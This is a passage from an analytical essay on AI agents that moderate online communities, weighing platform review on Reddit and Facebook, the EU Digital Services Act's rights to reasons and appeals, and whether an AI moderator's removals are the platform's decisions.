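Even if all three premises are true, they don't quite establish Neumann and colleagues' conclusion. They support keeping people in practice, protecting the wording of rules and checking new models, but a community can do all of this while an agent removes obvious spam without asking anyone.

The paper's more direct reason for the conclusion is that a language model can't take responsibility for its decisions. This is true, but moderators can answer for an agent they supervise properly, as they already do for their keyword filters. The objection is much stronger for a permanent ban, which someone should be able to defend in person, than for the removal of a spam link, which anyone can restore.

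Neumann and colleagues add that AI "can only look backward", because models learn from past language while a community's language keeps changing. This is a weakness when a word gains a new meaning, but moderators can add that meaning to the agent's instructions the same day if someone notices it.

Limiting the model to assistance may not preserve expertise either. In the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people who saw a model's suggestions chose most of the same labels. A moderator who approves an agent's suggestions all day officially makes every decision but may get very little practice at judging. Someone who judges 200 comments a month without seeing the agent's answers would probably retain more skill.

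## Review beyond the community by platforms and the law

Corrections depend on moderators being willing to make them. Suppose the railway forum is a subreddit, its agent has suspended Sam for 30 days over the joke to a brother, and the moderators refuse the appeal without reading it. Sam can complain to Reddit. A member in the European Union may also have rights under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on how online services moderate content. Neither route is likely to help Sam before the suspension ends.

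### What platforms will review

Reddit's Moderator Code of Conduct requires moderators to set clear expectations, respect other communities, stay active and moderate with integrity. For example, members can report moderators for taking money to approve posts or for sending people to disrupt another subreddit. The ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that Reddit opened proceedings under the code over interference with Jewish communities.

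Reddit's code for moderators doesn't cover a complaint that they misjudged a joke, and Reddit normally leaves individual removals and bans to each community. Sam might have a better complaint if the norm were still unwritten, because the code calls for moderators to publish rules that explain what they want from members. Similarly, Discord members can report a server for breaking Discord's guidelines, such as those on harassment, but the server's staff decide whom to ban.

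Formal action under Reddit's code seems rare. During the 2024 elections, Reddit contacted over 2,100 communities with advice and reminders about its policies, and cited six for violating the code. Most of the others had probably done nothing wrong, so these figures don't measure how often complaints succeed.

One reason not to rehear local decisions is their number. According to Reddit's *Transparency Report* (2023), people created 4.4 billion pieces of content in the first half of that year, and moderators removed 1.96% of it, or about 86 million pieces. If 1% of those removals led to a complaint, Reddit's staff would have nearly 4,800 cases a day, which would take about 400 hours to review at five minutes each.

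Reddit staff would also struggle to decide the cases. Reddit has no policy on whether railway modellers may tease newcomers, so an employee would have to either learn the norm from the moderators Sam is complaining about or invent one.

Yet Reddit may rely on local decisions when it judges a member's conduct across the site. Reddit's help page *Disrupting Communities* lists "being banned across several communities dealing with the same topics" as a possible sign of disruption. Several bans are good evidence if each moderator team reached its own view. But if five railway subreddits use Rules Hub and its model misreads the same slang in all of them, the five bans reflect one mistake. Reddit should at least read the posts behind such bans before relying on them.

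### When the platform makes the mistake

Communities sometimes need protection from the platform too. In June 2025, TechCrunch reported that Facebook had suspended thousands of groups, often for supposed nudity or links to terrorism. One was a bird photography group with nearly a million members. Many administrators suspected faulty AI moderation, while Facebook's owner, Meta, blamed a technical error and said it was fixing the problem. Administrators could appeal, but some advised each other to wait for the fix instead.

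A platform can also disrupt a community by banning one person, because a moderator who loses an account also loses the moderator role. Banned users may get little help, as DF5JT describes in *Reddit Bans 11-Year Account for GPL Game Post, Testing the EU's DSA*. In July 2026, DF5JT announced a free backgammon app in r/backgammon. Reddit's spam filter removed the post and permanently banned the user's 11-year-old account. DF5JT says that Reddit gave no reason and never answered the appeal, which the form limited to 250 characters.

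This account gives only one side, and DF5JT wasn't writing as a moderator. But r/backgammon's moderators couldn't have lifted a sitewide ban even if they had welcomed the post. If Reddit's filter banned the railway forum's only moderator in the same way, nobody would be left to hear members' appeals.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA regulates both the removal of illegal content and the enforcement of a provider's own terms. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, calls the DSA "due process regulation for companies". Four articles in the text published by the Council of the EU matter most to someone in Sam's position.

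| Article | What the provider must do | Does it apply to small firms? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Publish its restrictions and explain how it enforces them, including any use of algorithms and human review; enforce them objectively and proportionately | Yes |
| 17 | Give specific reasons when it removes or hides content or suspends an account | Yes |
| 20 | Let people complain free of charge for at least six months, and not decide complaints solely by automated means | No |
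| 21 | Cooperate with a certified outside body if the user takes the dispute there | No |

Article 19 creates the exemption for small firms, generally those with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. Firms lose the exemption if the European Commission designates their service as a very large online platform, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

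Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a small company that runs its own forum must give reasons for removals but doesn't have to provide a formal complaint system. A hobby forum that makes no money may fall outside the law altogether, because the law covers services normally provided for payment.

Under Article 17, the reasons must identify the rule, explain how the content broke it, state the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automation and tell the user how to challenge the decision. This covers much of what a good notice to Sam would contain. The duty also applies when a provider only reduces a post's visibility, so it would probably cover hiding a post until someone reviews it. It probably wouldn't cover a warning that persuades someone to abandon a draft, because the provider hasn't restricted anything.

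An exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content" covers ordinary spam. A single announcement of a free backgammon app hardly fits that description, so DF5JT appears to have a strong complaint if the account is accurate.

Article 20 requires decisions on complaints to be made "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff". This rules out having one AI remove a post and another make the final decision on the complaint without human supervision. It doesn't clearly require a person to read every complaint, and regulators or courts will have to decide how much supervision is enough. A system that lets an AI restore posts but leaves refusals to people seems to fit the purpose of the article, though the wording also requires supervision when a complaint succeeds.

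If the complaint fails, the user can choose any certified dispute body with the right expertise. The body must be independent of the platform, and it charges users little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. The body can't impose a binding settlement. It has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases, so Sam's suspension would probably be over before the decision arrived. Sam could also sue, but few people would do so over a temporary suspension.

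### How these rights have worked

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged internally. Maynard (2026), using the platforms' own reports, puts the share at about four in ten for the second half of 2025. Both figures depend on who complains, so neither is an error rate for moderation. Five large services, including TikTok and Facebook, account for most of the complaints in Maynard's figures.

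People still have trouble using the system. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights group, argued in a complaint against Facebook that the platform often left users unsure why it had removed a post or suspended an account, so they couldn't make a proper case. heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems* reports that Commission officials thought the owners of blocked Facebook pages would find it very hard to appeal. The accounting firm KPMG compared independent audits under the DSA and found that the rules on moderation, especially Article 20, drew the most negative opinions.

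Outside review depends on platforms' cooperation. AFP's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025) reports a complaint by Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, that platforms, and YouTube in particular, weren't cooperating enough. A right to a non-binding decision does little for users if the platform won't send the body the disputed post.

The DSA also requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who, before being warned, often filed clearly unfounded ones. Maynard found that platforms suspended far more people for unfounded complaints than for bad reports about others. The rule discourages abuse, but it could hurt someone whose dialect an AI keeps misreading. That person has to appeal often, and reviewers who misread it too will think the appeals are unfounded.

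### Whether an AI moderator's decision is the platform's

All of these rights concern decisions by a provider, such as Reddit. The DSA defines content moderation as activities "undertaken by providers of intermediary services", and it defines terms as the clauses that govern the contract between the provider and its users. A volunteer who removes a joke under a subreddit's own rule doesn't obviously fit either definition.

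Reddit's descriptions of its communities support this reading. In a filing to California, Reddit (2023) stated that the users who create and maintain communities set and enforce the rules there. Its transparency page likewise separates volunteer moderation from the company's enforcement of sitewide policy. Neither document was a legal argument about the DSA.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reads the law similarly. Gerlach and Putz (2022), in *The EU Digital Services Act*, wrote on the foundation's behalf that the DSA would apply only to rules set by service providers, leaving volunteers free to make and enforce their own. The foundation has an obvious interest in this reading, and the article came out before the law's final text.

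The argument is weaker for Rules Hub than for a volunteer working by hand, because Reddit's model interprets the rule and Reddit's software removes the post. Reddit's sitewide rules also tell users to abide by community rules, which might make those rules part of the contract between Reddit and its users. Article 17 requires reasons for a restriction "regardless of why or how it was imposed".

Husovec (2024), in *Content Moderation*, distinguishes moderation by providers, by users and by communities from a mixed model in which several of them act independently. Most social media use the mixed model. Rules Hub doesn't fit this model neatly, because Reddit and the moderators both contribute to the same decision.

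In *Mavrix v. LiveJournal*, a photo agency sued a blogging site over celebrity pictures that volunteer moderators had approved. A US appeals court held in 2017 that the moderators' actions might count as the company's if the moderators were its agents, which depended partly on how much control the company had over them. This was a copyright case under US law, so it doesn't settle anything in Europe. But a similar test would make Reddit more responsible for Rules Hub than for a bot that a moderator built independently.

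| Decision | Who set the rule? | Who or what judged the post? | Does the DSA give the author a right to reasons and an appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer removes a joke | Moderators | The volunteer | Probably not from Reddit |
| A volunteer's own bot removes it | Moderators | A model the volunteer chose | Probably not from Reddit |
| Rules Hub removes it | Moderators | Reddit's model | Unclear |
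| Reddit's filter bans an account | Reddit | Reddit's software | Yes |
| A small independent forum's agent removes a joke | The forum's operators | A model the operators chose | Reasons, if the DSA covers the forum, but no formal appeal |

Few moderators would like the consequences of treating Rules Hub's removals as Reddit's decisions. If someone complained, Reddit would have to restore any post that was neither illegal nor against its terms. If those terms didn't include a subreddit's rules, Reddit would have to restore nearly every harmless joke that Rules Hub removed from a forum like r/AskHistorians. A court could avoid this by treating the subreddit's rules as part of Reddit's terms. But Article 14 requires terms to be public and unambiguous, so moderators could then no longer safely use Rules Hub to enforce an unwritten norm.

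In return, members would have a right to reasons and to a complaint that no AI could decide alone. Platforms also have to upload their statements of reasons to a public database, which Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) discuss in *Trading nuance for scale* as a source of evidence about moderation. If Reddit had to include Rules Hub's decisions, outsiders could count its removals without the bulk access that Reddit is closing off.

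### Reddit's new duties in 2026

The European Commission designated Reddit a very large online platform on 31 August 2026, less than four weeks after the wider release of Rules Hub. Reddit had declared that it had enough monthly users in the EU to qualify. It has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. These duties include assessing and reducing the risks that the service and its algorithms pose, including risks to fundamental rights.

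The duty to assess these risks could help members even if Rules Hub's decisions legally belong to volunteers, because it covers the design of Reddit's service. For example, if the model removed posts for using one minority's slang across thousands of subreddits, Reddit would have a hard time arguing that this was a matter for each team of moderators. The duty wouldn't help Sam, since one misjudged joke isn't a systemic risk.

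The Commission has also reviewed how the DSA defines very large platforms and how it interacts with other laws. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission concluded inquiry into Digital Services Act application* (2025) records that the Commission submitted its report in November 2025. The report didn't itself change the rights in Articles 14 to 21.

### What the Electronic Frontier Foundation recommends

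The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, published eight recommendations in July 2026. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, address six of them to companies:

1. Use automation to help human moderators, not to replace them.
2. Disclose when and how automation affects decisions.
3. Audit automated systems for bias, especially in languages with little training data, marginalised groups and conflict zones.
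4. Let users appeal and supply context, with human moderators deciding promptly.
5. Assess the effects of moderation on human rights regularly and publish the results.
6. Audit outside suppliers against the same standards.

The other two are for lawmakers, who should avoid laws that require automated moderation, even indirectly, and shouldn't dictate platforms' design choices to favour or suppress particular speech.

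The fourth recommendation is stricter than the DSA because people would decide appeals instead of only supervising the process. It would also stop an AI from granting an appeal by itself, which would delay some obvious corrections.

Strong evidence supports the recommendation on audits. York and McSherry cite leaked Meta documents showing that the company's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. But three volunteers running a subreddit can't audit a language model for bias in Arabic dialects, whereas Reddit can, and it also controls the model. A sensible division of responsibility would have Reddit test the model and the moderators answer appeals about their own norms.

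### Common safeguards and self-rule

The case for outside safeguards is clearest in a community whose moderators treat people badly. Members usually can't vote the moderators out and may have nowhere else to go. A right to be given reasons for a decision and a reply from a human would give members some protection, even if the moderators opposed it.

Husovec thinks the DSA strikes a reasonable balance because companies can still write their own rules but no longer have the last word on what those rules mean. That balance works better for a company with a detailed policy than for a small forum. Much of the railway forum's norm on teasing lies in how its moderators interpret "be constructive", so an outsider who takes over that interpretation is in effect setting the norm.

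Outside review can also make communities more alike. If Reddit had to pay for disputes about subreddit rules, it could save money by letting Rules Hub enforce only rules that outsiders find easy to judge. Rules Hub would still enforce bans on spam, but it might not enforce a norm about which jokes suit newcomers. Moderators could still enforce that norm by hand if they had the time.

Legal scholars and campaigners describe similar pressures on a larger scale. Husovec expects the DSA to speed up standardisation and the outsourcing of moderation. In *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised*, Enarsson (2025) argues that EU rules in effect require advanced moderation that combines automation with human oversight, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Gerlach and Putz warned that rules designed for big commercial sites could be devastating for projects like Wikipedia.

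The exemptions for small firms reduce this pressure on independent forums. They don't help a small subreddit, because Reddit is large. A community with 40 members could therefore face more formal procedures on Reddit than on its own server.

Removing the safeguards wouldn't necessarily protect variety either. York and McSherry quote a 2025 declaration in which UN and regional human rights experts warned that AI moderation risks "homogenisation of expression". Thousands of subreddits that use the same model may drift towards the same idea of politeness even without pressure from regulators. In that case, a right to challenge the model's interpretation could protect a local norm, as long as the people hearing the challenge know the community.

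One compromise is to limit outside review mostly to procedure. A reviewer would check whether Sam received a reason, whether the norm existed before the joke, and whether a person read the appeal. If no person had read it, the reviewer would pause the suspension and send the case back to the moderators, who would still decide what counts as teasing. Long bans would justify a fuller review than single removals. Husovec accepts, to a limited extent, that more serious consequences call for stronger procedures.

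This procedure would take a small community little effort, since the moderators could answer Sam in two sentences. It would help customers less on the company subreddit that bans "negativity", because the moderators there could follow it and still refuse every appeal. To help those customers, a reviewer would have to judge the rule itself, and a reviewer with that power could also overrule r/AskHistorians.
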